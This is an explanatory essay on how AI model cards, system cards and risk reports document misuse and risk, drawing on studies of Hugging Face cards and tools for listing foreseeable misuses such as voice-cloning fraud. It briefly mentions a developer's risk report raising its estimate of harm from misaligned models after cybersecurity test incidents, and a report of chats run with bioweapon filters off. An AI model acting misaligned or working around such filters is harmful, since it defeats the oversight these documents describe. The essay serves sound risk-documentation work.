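# How AI model documentation reports misuse and risk: completeness and specificity

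## What model documentation is and what its risk sections are for

Model documentation is the written material an AI developer publishes about a trained model. It describes what the model does, its intended uses, how it performed in tests and what could go wrong once other people have it. The best-known form is the model card, which accompanies a model on release. Developers of large models also publish system cards, which are longer and cover a model together with its safeguards, and some publish company-wide safety frameworks and periodic risk reports. The sections on misuse and risk exist because few people outside the developer can test the model themselves, yet they have to decide whether to adopt or regulate it, or are affected by how others use it.

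### The model card of 2019

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which later writers date to 2019 because it was presented at a conference that January. They objected that developers released models for use in medicine, hiring and policing with very little documentation, so systematic errors came to light only after people had suffered from them. They cite commercial face recognition software that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

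"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections. The first two give basic facts about the model and its intended use. The next five cover the factors that may change the results, the measures chosen, the test data, the training data and the results. The last two cover ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Most of the proposal concerns performance, which developers were to report separately for different groups of people. Misuse has no section of its own, and the material on it falls under three of the nine.

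The section on intended use has prompts for the primary uses, the primary users and the out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of an out-of-scope list from warning labels on food and toys. Their sample entries are technical, such as a note that a model is unsuitable for texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Such a list protects well-meaning users from mistakes, but it was not designed with hostile users in mind.

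The ethical considerations section comes closer to an analysis of misuse. In it, the developer states whether the model uses sensitive data, whether anyone could use it for decisions about health or safety, what the developer did to reduce risk, and which known uses are "especially fraught". A prompt on risks and harms also asks who might be harmed, how likely the harm is, and how severe it would be. A full answer would amount to a small risk assessment, but developers who cannot determine these things need only note that they considered them and that they remain unknown. The caveats and recommendations section covers remaining issues, such as groups missing from the test data or advice to users.

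The two sample cards in the paper do not meet this standard. For a model that detects smiles in photographs, the ethical considerations are only that the faces belong to celebrities and that no new information about them was inferred. For a model that scores the toxicity of online comments, they are five company values and a note on user privacy. Neither entry identifies who could be harmed, how likely the harm is or how severe it would be. The out-of-scope entries are much better. For example, the smile detector's entry gives readers a reason they can act on for not using the model to detect emotions, which is that the annotators labelled physical appearance rather than feelings.

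*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a paper on having a language model draft the card, still uses the original headings "Ethical Considerations" and "Caveats and Recommendations" and keeps the provision for unknown risks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they recommended outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

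### System cards, frameworks and risk reports

The 2019 format suited a model with one task. System cards came into use for general-purpose chatbots, which perform thousands of tasks and run behind filters and monitoring that some users try hard to get around. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports on the model's capabilities and then on tests of its safeguards, its honesty and its safety when it acts as an agent. It also assesses alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer, Anthropic, intended. Anthropic says this testing informed its decision to deploy the model under a set of protections it calls the AI Safety Level 3 Standard, so a system card of this kind is partly a justification for releasing the model.

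The names for these documents are not used consistently. In the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry records that "model card" was corrected to "system card" on one page, and an entry four days later refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". Readers can identify these documents more reliably by what they cover than by their titles.

A safety framework applies to a whole company. It sets capability thresholds and the protections the company plans to have in place when a model reaches them. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework, covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For such systems, the policy sets out filters, access controls and continual attempts by the company to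 break its own safeguards. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. A company could therefore follow this kind of framework fully without publishing anything under it about ordinary fraud.

The same policy provides for risk reports, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in February 2026. The company publishes a system card with a model, but it publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all the models it has publicly deployed on a given date and some that it uses only internally. The report sets out the threat models (the specific ways a model might do harm), the test evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk. The February 2026 report is more than 100 pages long, with one appendix redacted. In *Anthropic's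 RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an outside research organisation, judged the new reports valuable for transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

These documents depend on one another. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 based its argument partly on the claim that the new model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. On 14 August, the company published a risk report that raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Its next system card, in September, refers to that report, where Anthropic discusses its increased uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Someone who read only the July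 card would have missed the change. Anyone judging a developer's documentation therefore has to collect the whole set and check the dates.

### Who reads a risk section, and for what decision

One hypothetical example is an open-weight voice-cloning model. Open-weight means the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it. Given ten seconds of recorded speech, this model reads any text aloud in the speaker's voice. Its developer intended it for audiobooks, film dubbing and speech aids for people who have lost their voice.

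A software developer choosing between this model and a rival needs to know how their risks differ, for instance whether one of them marks its output as synthetic. An insurance company considering a telephone system built on the model must decide whether to buy it and on what conditions. A regulator has to judge whether the model's developer examined the dangers it should have, and whether to intervene. An outside researcher needs to know the method behind a reported test result, as well as the number, to decide whether to believe it and what to test next. A woman whose voice a stranger has cloned from a wedding video never chose the model, but she needs to find out whom to contact and what the model's developer knew beforehand.

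Mitchell and colleagues listed seven groups of readers for model cards, including software developers, organisations considering adopting a model, policymakers and "impacted individuals", who might use a card to pursue remedies. The list has no separate entry for outside researchers. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays the concern that this kind of documentation may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected by a model's outputs.

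Some direct evidence on what developers want comes from *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), a study that also found risk sections in only 14% of the cards on a large public hub. The researchers held 40-minute sessions with 16 AI developers. Each participant discussed the card of a model they had recently used, then decided whether to use a given language model in a chatbot that answers questions about job applicants' CVs and helps to filter them. The participants found task labels such as "text generation" too general and asked for concrete applications, such as a journalist producing news summaries. They also wanted risks listed in order of importance, linked to particular uses, and accompanied by steps they could take to address each one. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, but the requests are modest, and a developer who knows the model could meet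 most of them.

### The basic terms

The terms below recur wherever people discuss risk sections. The examples all concern the voice-cloning model.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | A use the developer designed the model for and supports | An author narrates her audiobook in her own cloned voice |
| Out-of-scope use | A use the developer says the model does not suit or may not serve, whether or not anyone means harm | A clinic has the model read out dosage instructions in a language it handles badly |
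| Foreseeable misuse | A use outside the intended ones that a developer could expect from ordinary human behaviour or known abuse | A caller imitates a relative to obtain money |
| Model-specific risk | A risk that comes from this model's own capabilities, data or limits | Ten seconds of speech are enough, so a voicemail greeting will do |
| Use-specific risk | A risk tied to a particular application, user and affected person | Customers lose savings at a bank that accepts a voice as proof of identity |
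| Inherent risk | The risk before safeguards apply | The fraud to expect from a release with no protection at all |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards | The fraud to expect once the output carries a watermark that some users remove |

Out-of-scope use and foreseeable misuse overlap, but the developer decides what is out of scope, while whether a misuse is foreseeable depends on how people behave. A misuse is therefore still foreseeable if the developer leaves it off the list. Article 3(13) of the EU AI Act also refers to behaviour, defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that is "not in accordance with its intended purpose" but that could follow from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from the way the system interacts with other software, AI or not. The definition is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's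 *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that the July 2026 amendments left it unchanged. The Act uses it in the legal duties for high-risk systems. The definition doesn't require malice, so the clinic's misuse in the table may be as foreseeable as the fraudster's, and a list that covered only criminals would omit it.

Under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose depends on promotional and sales materials as well as technical documentation. A developer who advertises a voice model with an imitation of a living film star has arguably made imitation part of its intended purpose, even if the model card lists imitation as out of scope.

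Rao and colleagues distinguish model-specific risk from use-specific risk. To illustrate model-specific risk, they compare two image generators, one trained on sexual or violent pictures and the other on safe ones, and say that only the first may need a prominent warning about abusive output. Their example of use-specific risk is biased transcription, which harms particular people once someone uses the model to transcribe a virtual meeting. They argue that certain risks, such as those arising from how people interact with a system, emerge only when the writer has a use in mind. A card that covers only the model's technical limits will therefore miss these risks.

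*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two definitions of risk. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The AI Act uses the second definition, which matters more to most readers of a risk section. Damage to the developer's reputation would count as a risk of the voice model under the first definition, while the second covers harms such as the grandparent's lost savings.

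A safeguard is any measure that lowers a risk, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or restricted access. Residual risk, or "leftover risk" in Anthropic's policy, is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. It matters to someone deciding whether to rely on a model, but it depends on where the model runs. If the voice-cloning developer also offers an online service, a filter on its servers lowers the risk of that service but not of the downloaded copies, so the same weights have a different residual risk in each setting.

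### Completeness and specificity

Completeness is the share of relevant misuses and risks that a document addresses at all. Specificity is how fully an entry names the actor, use, harm, evidence and safeguard. A specific entry would be false of some other model. A document can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Suppose the developer of the voice model writes a card with ten risks: fraud, bypassing of banks' voice logins, political disinformation, harassment, sexual audio of real people, lost work for voice actors, privacy breaches, poor results for some accents, false evidence in court and a general loss of trust in recordings. Each gets one line, such as "the model could be misused for fraud". If those ten are all the risks that matter, the card is complete, but the line on fraud gives no actor, victim, evidence or safeguard, and it would be just as true of a text model or an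 image generator.

Now suppose a different card describes a single scenario. A caller takes ten seconds of a student's speech from a public video, clones the voice, calls the student's grandparents at night and asks for bail money. The developer gives the likely loss and reports a listening test in which relatives took the clone for the real person in 31 of 50 calls. The safeguard is an inaudible watermark, which the developer admits telephone compression often destroys. (The model and these figures are invented.) The entry is highly specific but covers only one risk in ten.

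A bank's fraud team could use the scenario straight away, for instance by advising customers to hang up and call the relative back on a known number, but a voice actor would learn nothing from it. From the list of ten, she could at least see that the developer had considered her trade, and a researcher could get some idea of what to test. Averaging completeness and specificity would give both cards a middling score and hide what is wrong with each, so an assessor should record the two separately.

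Specificity is also easier to judge than completeness. A reader can assess it from the entry alone, by asking whether the entry would still be true of another model. Judging completeness requires a full list of the model's risks. The first card counts as complete only because the example stipulates that there are ten risks, and real models come with no such list. Ziosi and colleagues point to a growing number of published taxonomies of harm, but they consider methods for anticipating misuse immature, particularly for systems whose capabilities depend on prompting and on the tools that others connect to them. They add that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. If developers check their documentation only against their own private lists, it will appear complete whenever it covers every item, so the list has to come from somewhere else. One source is past incidents,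 and Rao and colleagues used 649 of them from a public database of AI harms and failures to suggest risks that a model's developer might have overlooked.

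## What risk sections on open model hubs contain

Hugging Face is the largest public hub for sharing AI models. Uploaders write their own model cards, the hub does not standardise the content, and the cards do not undergo anything like scientific peer review. The cards therefore show what developers write about risk when they are largely free to choose.

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) counted the cards that discuss risk, sorted the risks that developers mention, and compared them with the harms that news outlets have reported. Three of the five authors had also worked on *RiskRAG*.

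### How the researchers built the catalog

In July 2024, Hugging Face held 765,973 models, and 461,181 of them (60%) had a model card. Rao and colleagues searched the cards for sections that mentioned risks, limitations, bias, ethical considerations, out-of-scope uses, misuse, responsibility or safety. A keyword search like this counts a heading even if nothing useful follows it, and it misses warnings phrased in other words.

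Many sections were identical, so the researchers kept one copy of each, from the most downloaded model that used it. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with definitions and examples, to identify the sections that discussed risk and restate each separate risk as a short phrase starting with a verb, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". They revised their instructions until the output matched human annotations, measured 90% agreement on a sample of 50 cards, and reviewed all the extracted risks themselves. Software merged near-identical phrases, leaving 3,588 risks, which two of the researchers cut by hand to the 2,863 in the published catalog.

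GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the seven categories of the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks. It classified each risk three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50 risks, and on 83% of the repository's own risks, which people had already categorised by hand. When the researchers reviewed the finished catalog, however, they judged fewer than 1% of the entries misclassified. The gap probably arises because the categories overlap, so someone checking a label can accept one they would not have chosen. Differences of a few points between categories therefore mean little. The counts of missing and copied sections are more reliable, because they depend on matching text rather than on a language model's judgement.

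### Missing, blank and copied sections

*RiskRAG* reports that only 14% of the cards had a risk section, and that most of those sections had no useful content. The table gives Rao and colleagues' counts and adds each one's share of all cards.

| Model cards in July 2024 | Number | Share of all cards |
|---|---|---|
| All cards | 461,181 | 100% |
| Cards with a risk-related section | 64,116 | 13.9% |
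| Cards with the default template still unfilled in that section | 52,983 | 11.5% |
| Cards with substantive risk information | 9,668 | 2.1% |
| Cards with distinct risk text, after removal of exact copies | 2,672 | 0.6% |

About 85% of the risk sections (54,448) contained no real information about risk. In nearly all of these, the developer had left in place the hub's default prompt, which asks for details of the model's risks. Most of the others referred readers to another model's card. The 14% figure is therefore about seven times the share of cards with any real risk information.

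Rao and colleagues also found that 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. Much of this duplication comes from template text that developers left untouched, but developers also copy substantive text. The 9,668 cards with substantive information contain at most 2,672 distinct texts, so at least 6,996 of them (72%) repeat another card word for word.

Copying can be reasonable, because a derivative model, made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another model, inherits many of the original's weaknesses, and its developer may have nothing to add about them. But the changes can bring new risks. Suppose someone fine-tunes the voice-cloning model on one politician's speeches and copies the original risk section. The section may still be right about audiobooks and accents, but the original developer had no reason to discuss the new model's most obvious misuse, which is faking that politician's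 voice.

### What developers write about risk

Rao and colleagues found that many entries were too vague for readers to learn anything about a particular model. Their examples include "makes mistakes", "generates confusion", "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly", and a statement that the model "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". All of these would be true of almost any language model.

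Other entries are precise, and they mostly concern technical limits. Developers reported that models performed badly on certain dialects, on images with JPEG compression artefacts or on texts longer than 128 tokens, or that they misidentified the emotion "fear". One card warned of a bias towards female anime characters. Users can act on such entries, for example by testing a model on the dialect their customers speak. Developers also warned against some uses, such as replacing professional legal advice or serving as the only basis for urgent medical decisions.

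Entries on misuse tend to be weaker. One entry in the catalog, for a text-to-video model, reads "outputs realistic faces". Rao and colleagues point out that this capability could lead to many different harms and that the entry doesn't help readers prevent any of them. Realistic faces could be used in a romance scam, a fake political endorsement or an advertisement made with an actor's consent. The entry doesn't specify who might abuse the capability or who would be harmed.

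Discrimination and toxicity make up 44% of the risks in the catalog, and system failures and limitations another 37%, nearly all of them about a lack of capability or robustness. Misinformation accounts for about 10%, malicious use for 4%, and privacy and security for 3%. The remaining two categories, overreliance on AI and socioeconomic and environmental harm, each account for less than 2%. This pattern arises partly because 62% of the models on the hub are language models, which have long had a reputation for bias.

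An earlier study of the hub, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), found the same preference for technical matters. It analysed all 32,111 cards on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022, when 43% of the hub's models had one, and used keywords to identify their sections. About 74% of the cards described the model's training, but only 17.4% discussed its limitations and 15.4% its evaluation.

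To identify the sections' themes, Liang and colleagues used software to group sentences with similar meanings, then labelled the groups by hand. A section needed just one sentence on a theme to count as covering it, yet only 8.1% of the completed sections on uses covered misapplication, which includes malicious use, use in high-stakes settings and other out-of-scope uses. Of the completed sections on limitations, 30.1% discussed flaws in the data and 27.2% discussed flaws in the model.

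The most popular models had fuller cards. Of the 100 most downloaded, 39% had a limitations section, and 44.6% of their completed sections on uses mentioned misapplication. Disclaimers appeared in 89.2% of their limitations sections, compared with 11.6% across the hub. Some were warnings that a model was only for demonstration, while others assigned third parties responsibility for reducing the risks. A longer limitations section on a popular card may therefore consist partly of liability language.

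### Changes from 2022 to 2026

Rao and colleagues used the same 32,111 cards to measure change over time, and they report that the share with a risk section fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024. However, their paper gives two counts for 2022. The methods section and a table give 5,546 cards with a risk section, or 17.3% of the total. The results section gives 4,546, or 14.2%, which would mean almost no fall.

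The higher count is probably correct. It fits better with the paper's report that 95% of the 2022 sections were duplicates, and Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in a similar share of the same cards. But the lower count fits the next calculation, which subtracts 367 sections without risk information to leave 4,179 with some. At least one of the printed figures must be wrong, and the paper doesn't include enough information to tell which.

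Whichever figure is wrong, the share of cards with substantive risk information fell much more, from between 13% and 16% in 2022 to 2.1% in 2024. Blank sections account for most of that drop, since sections without risk information rose from at most about 1,400 to more than 54,000. The number of distinct risk texts grew from 322 to 2,672 over the same period, but the number of cards grew about fourteenfold. The average length of those texts fell from 883 characters to 760.

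Rao and colleagues suggest that coverage fell because many newer models derive from existing ones and reuse their risk sections. Reuse could explain the copied text but not the blank templates. The decline had also begun before 2022. After adjusting for model type, Liang and colleagues found that the share of cards with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week, while the share with a training section was rising.

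Both datasets are now old for a hub that has grown so quickly. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, found 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and examined the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a tool that turns a model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of the model's data, licence, documentation and other components. The tool extracted technical limitations for 16.7% of the models and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%.

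These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% from 2024, because Erfan and colleagues measured the fields that their tool could fill and included models without cards if they had a record of use. The tool found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. That almost certainly reflects a limit of the tool, because many cards do have such a statement. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts text may affect which fields appear.

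Almost every inventory had a model description, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) contained more than a placeholder. The tool's limits may also have lowered this number, but it shows that counting fields without reading them can be misleading. The tool found documented technical limitations for 49% of models that linked to a research paper and declared a dataset, and for 7% of models that did neither.

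Two smaller reviews suggest that cards for well-known models cover risk more often. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, searched 18 popular cards from a February 2026 snapshot for material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and found some in 12. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that about 65% covered safety evaluation, though often superficially. Neither review separated original risk text from copied text, so the 2024 counts are still the better guide to how much risk text developers write themselves.

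### Reported risks and recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues also asked whether developers write about the risks that go on to cause harm. They compared the model cards with the MIT Risk Repository, which represents researchers' views, and with the public AI Incident Database, which *RiskRAG* also drew on. In January 2025, that database had 869 incidents, drawn from 4,406 media reports. The table shows four of the seven categories.

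| Category | Developers' risk mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. In one case, scammers used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. By contrast, the two categories that developers mention most make up a smaller share of incidents than of model cards. Discrimination and toxicity account for 27% of incidents and system failures for 24%, together still about half.

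Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use. The evidence for researchers is thin, since 17% is not far below 22%. The gap for developers is much larger, but several features of the comparison make it hard to interpret.

The incidents come from news reports that contributors submit and volunteer editors review. Journalists are more likely to hear about a deepfake of a politician than about a CV filter that quietly ranks some applicants lower, and the rejected applicants may never find out. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage may bias the database. They also note that systemic harms develop slowly and attract less news, so they defend the researchers' attention to socioeconomic effects even though few recorded incidents involve such effects. If news reports undercount slow harms, they also inflate the share of sudden and dramatic ones,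 so the figures for malicious use call for the same caution.

The incidents also involve deployed products, which may not use any model from Hugging Face. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. In another, Google's image search returned rows of male chief executives before the first woman, a Barbie doll. A better model card on the hub could not have prevented either incident. The researchers did not trace incidents to particular models and check whether their cards warned of the harm, which would have been a more direct test.

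Comparing percentages can also mislead, because adding technical limits to a card lowers the share of entries about misuse without making the card any worse. A developer who lists nine technical limits and one serious misuse devotes 10% of the entries to misuse. Developers have good reason to list many technical limits, because they know things about the model that outsiders can't easily discover. Many models on the hub, such as one that sorts photographs of leaves by species, would also be of little use to a criminal, so the right share of misuse entries for them may be close to zero.

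The 4% figure is also ambiguous. Rao and colleagues state that the comparison uses all 37,401 risk mentions from the cards, including duplicates, but the percentages for developers match those they give for the 2,863 distinct entries in the catalog. The 4% could therefore mean about 1,500 mentions or about 115 entries. Classification errors are more likely to have raised the misuse count for developers than lowered it, because when GPT-4o disagreed with the human labels in the MIT repository, it most often wrongly chose malicious use.

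The comparison therefore can't show that developers should devote 22% of their entries to malicious use. The cards support the more limited criticism that entries on misuse are rare and some are as vague as "outputs realistic faces". Individual incidents are still useful, since one well-documented scam with a cloned voice makes that misuse foreseeable for the developer of a voice-cloning model, whatever share of all incidents such scams represent.

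### The download trial

Developers might put more effort into model cards if detailed cards attracted users. Liang and colleagues tested whether they do by adding detailed cards to 42 models on Hugging Face. The models were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the new cards, which averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each.

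The researchers uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 in the following week. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. To keep the most popular models from dominating the result, they divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average. They then fitted this equation:

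Y = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × after + β₃ × (treated × after)

Y is a model's adjusted downloads. "Treated" equals 1 for models that received a card and 0 for the others, and "after" equals 1 for the weeks following the upload and 0 for those before. β₂ measures how downloads changed in the control group, and β₃ measures any additional change in the treated group. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as a week of low downloads across the whole hub.

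In the batch of 16, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads in the control group did not change significantly. In the larger batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2% with new cards and 2.4% without them. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain why only one batch showed an increase. Because the groups were small, chance could account for much of the difference between the batches.

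The study by Wu and colleagues covers far more models but is observational. Among 66,909 models, the median card length was 451 words for the most downloaded 10% and 234 words for the bottom 80%. Wu and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. A well-known developer may attract downloads through its reputation and also have staff to write longer cards. Download counts also include automated requests from software, which continue whether or not anyone reads the card.

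Liang and colleagues added whole cards, so their trial could not separate the effect of a risk section from that of usage instructions or a description of the training data. Even a clear rise in downloads would have been little evidence about risk sections. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a risk section works, because one that works can reduce the number of users. This would happen if the card for the voice-cloning model persuaded a bank not to use the model to check customers' identities.

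## Listing foreseeable misuses and writing them up

Getting from a vague entry such as "outputs realistic faces" to a warning that readers can act on takes six steps:

1. List what the model can do and what it does badly.
2. List the people who might plausibly use or abuse it, and the people they might affect.
3. Cross the two lists to get particular uses.
4. Check those uses against incident databases and developers' own reports of observed abuse.
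5. Rank the misuses.
6. Write an entry for each misuse that ranks high enough.

Even AI practitioners find it hard to list foreseeable misuses without help, though a simple form can make it easier. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, teams filled in one of three existing questionnaires for a hypothetical video chatbot. The researchers concluded that such forms can help people imagine and reduce harms. Other researchers have built software that suggests uses, harms or past incidents, and their user studies suggest where people go wrong.

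### What makes a misuse foreseeable

The AI Act's definition refers to behaviour that a developer could reasonably expect, but it gives no method for deciding what to expect. A workable test is to count a misuse as foreseeable, even if no case has come to light, when the model can carry it out or make it much easier and someone has both a motive and access to the model.

Fraudsters imitated relatives on the telephone long before voice cloning existed. A voice-cloning model makes the imitation more convincing, so its developer could predict this misuse even without a prior AI incident. The developer could hardly predict attacks on door locks that open to their owner's voice if nobody sold such locks when the model was released. Once the locks are on sale, the misuse becomes foreseeable and belongs in the next version of the model card.

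*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a shared collection of Risk Cards, each describing a single risk of language models. Anyone may add a card, but it needs a credible citation or a clear scenario showing how the harm comes about, and the researchers see no need for a card without clear evidence of harm. This rule keeps speculation out of the collection. A developer about to release a new capability should be less strict, because nobody has yet had the chance to abuse it. The developer can include a misuse with no known cases on the card by stating that there are none and explaining why they expect some.

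### Crossing capabilities with people

The model's capabilities are the natural place to start the list, because the developer knows them better than anyone. For the voice-cloning model, the list should also include its poor handling of some languages, because well-meaning people encounter a model's weaknesses.

The list of people should include those who mean no harm as well as those who do. Crossing the two lists gives a grid like this one:

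| Person | Copies a voice from ten seconds of speech | Runs on the user's own machine | Handles some languages badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Leaves a voicemail as a company's director | Makes thousands of messages with no account to ban | Picks victims who speak well-supported languages |
| Former partner | Fakes a threat or a confession | Makes sexual audio that no filter stops | No obvious misuse |
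| Clinic | Clones a trusted nurse without asking her | Keeps patients' details in-house | Plays patients the wrong dosage |
| Campaign worker | Fakes a remark by a rival candidate | Leaves no record with the developer | Garbles names in a minority language |

Some cells contain a legitimate use or nothing at all. For example, the clinic has a legitimate reason to keep patients' details in-house, though the same feature protects the former partner from detection. Each remaining cell is a candidate for the list of misuses.

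People and language models both tend to fill such a grid with familiar uses. Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) addressed this in their tool, ExploreGen, by giving GPT-4 a list of 46 areas of life, such as education and social media, taken mostly from the AI Act. The user enters the name of a technology, and the tool returns uses with five fields: the area, the purpose, the capability involved, the organisation or person using the system, and the person it affects. It also labels each use as existing, upcoming or unlikely, and assigns it to a risk class under the AI Act.

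For facial recognition, ExploreGen produced 138 uses, eight of which it labelled unlikely. The researchers compared these with 75 uses they had found in 97 research papers. ExploreGen had covered 72 of the 75, counting loose matches. One of the three it missed was a pair of smart glasses that display the names and social media activity of people the wearer looks at. The glasses are an obvious aid to stalking, so a list with high coverage can still omit a use that belongs in a risk section.

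Twenty-five practitioners then rated the uses. Both the developers and the compliance experts rarely encountered about half of them in their work, which suggests that the tool broadened their view. Three compliance experts rated each use, and the majority agreed with the tool's risk class 94.5% of the time. But the three agreed with one another only moderately, and Herdel and colleagues suspect that some simply accepted the tool's label. The compliance experts found the tool useful, but the developers were less sure what to do with it. One developer found the long list overwhelming, and another explained that developers are usually given a use to build and think about its risks afterwards.

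ExploreGen prompts for realistic applications, so a developer who wants misuses has to add the abusers. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) describe AHA!, a tool that comes closer to producing a list of harms. Its user describes a planned system and lists the errors the system might make. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggests who might be affected, and the tool arranges these people and the errors in a grid. For each cell, the tool writes the beginning of a short story, such as one about a qualified applicant rejected by a hiring system. Paid crowd workers and GPT-3 then complete the sentence "you may be harmed because...".

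The researchers tried AHA! on five systems, including ones for hiring, loans and diagnosis, and collected 4,113 answers. They judged 93% of these meaningful, which meant that the answer described a real harm relevant to the system, though not necessarily a likely one. Nine specialists in responsible AI reviewed the results and found harms and affected groups that they believed they would have missed. They disagreed about whether a team should see the suggestions at the start or only after making its own list. They also noted that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reviewing a great many of them.

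AHA!'s grid consists of people and errors, so it suits the clinic's case better than the fraudster's, in which the model works as designed. In the pilot tests, when the story left open how someone would use the system's output, both the crowd workers and GPT-3 tended to describe problematic uses instead of harmful consequences. Buçinca and colleagues added detail to prevent that, but a developer looking for misuses could leave the use open on purpose and replace the errors in the columns with capabilities.

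### Checking the list against recorded abuse

Developers can find evidence for the entries on their list by looking up incidents that match them. To find missing entries, they have to start with incidents involving similar systems and check whether the list covers each one. Suppose a search for cloned voices turns up a faked recording of a head teacher, made by a colleague with a grudge. The grid above doesn't include colleagues. Adding them would also lead the developer to faked complaints and faked resignations, which they wouldn't have thought of by considering only the fraudster and the former partner.

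Several tools make the search easier. According to a summary in *RiskLens* (2026), BLIP extracts undesirable consequences of technology from online articles and sorts them. Farsight (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) works inside the software people use to write prompts for new AI applications. It compares the user's prompt with articles in the AI Incident Database and shows those closest in meaning. It also uses a language model to suggest uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit in a branching diagram.

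Before finishing Farsight's design, the researchers interviewed ten people at Google who wrote such prompts. Three of the four with expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms at that stage, but none of the other six did. In a later study with 42 people, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. This result is more useful than a high satisfaction score because it concerns what people could do without the tool. Participants also focused more on the people who would use or be affected by the application and less on the model. But Farsight doesn't help with safeguards, so its output is at most half of an entry.

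A list of foreseeable misuses is easier to compare with hundreds of incidents if both carry the same labels. The codebook in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) applies one set of labels to AI incidents and to passages in company disclosures. The labels cover who would suffer, the type of harm, the type of risk and the level at which the harm arises. A developer who labels the list and the incidents in this way can count the combinations that appear only among the incidents. For each passage, the codebook also records whether the AI belongs to the company, to someone else such as an attacker or competitor, or to nobody in particular. This label is useful for model cards too, because a general remark about the dangers of AI doesn't describe a risk of the developer's own model.

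Incident databases miss harms that never reach the news. Developers that run their models as online services can also draw on the abuse they detect among their own users. Reports of this abuse can reveal attempts that failed before making the news, but they include only what the developer noticed and chose to publish, and they can't cover copies of a model that people run themselves. The developer of the voice model would learn something from another company's report on banned accounts, but it still couldn't see how people use downloaded copies of its own model.

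### When to stop, and models with too many uses

Listing the foreseeable misuses of a general-purpose chatbot can look hopeless, because it can write for anyone in any area of life and combining the entries on the lists would produce thousands of uses. Derczynski and colleagues accept that nobody can identify every risk of language models, particularly as the risks change over time and between applications. Herdel and colleagues consider a complete list impossible even for facial recognition, because each use can occur in so many places and affect so many kinds of people.

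A useful list can have far fewer entries than there are misuses, because many misuses call for the same response. Two misuses belong in one entry if the same capability enables both and the same safeguards and advice would deal with both. For example, one entry on forged official letters covers a chatbot writing fake letters from a tax office or a bank. A romance scam needs its own entry because the victim receives months of friendly messages, and a filter that checks each message separately may find nothing wrong until the fraudster asks for money.

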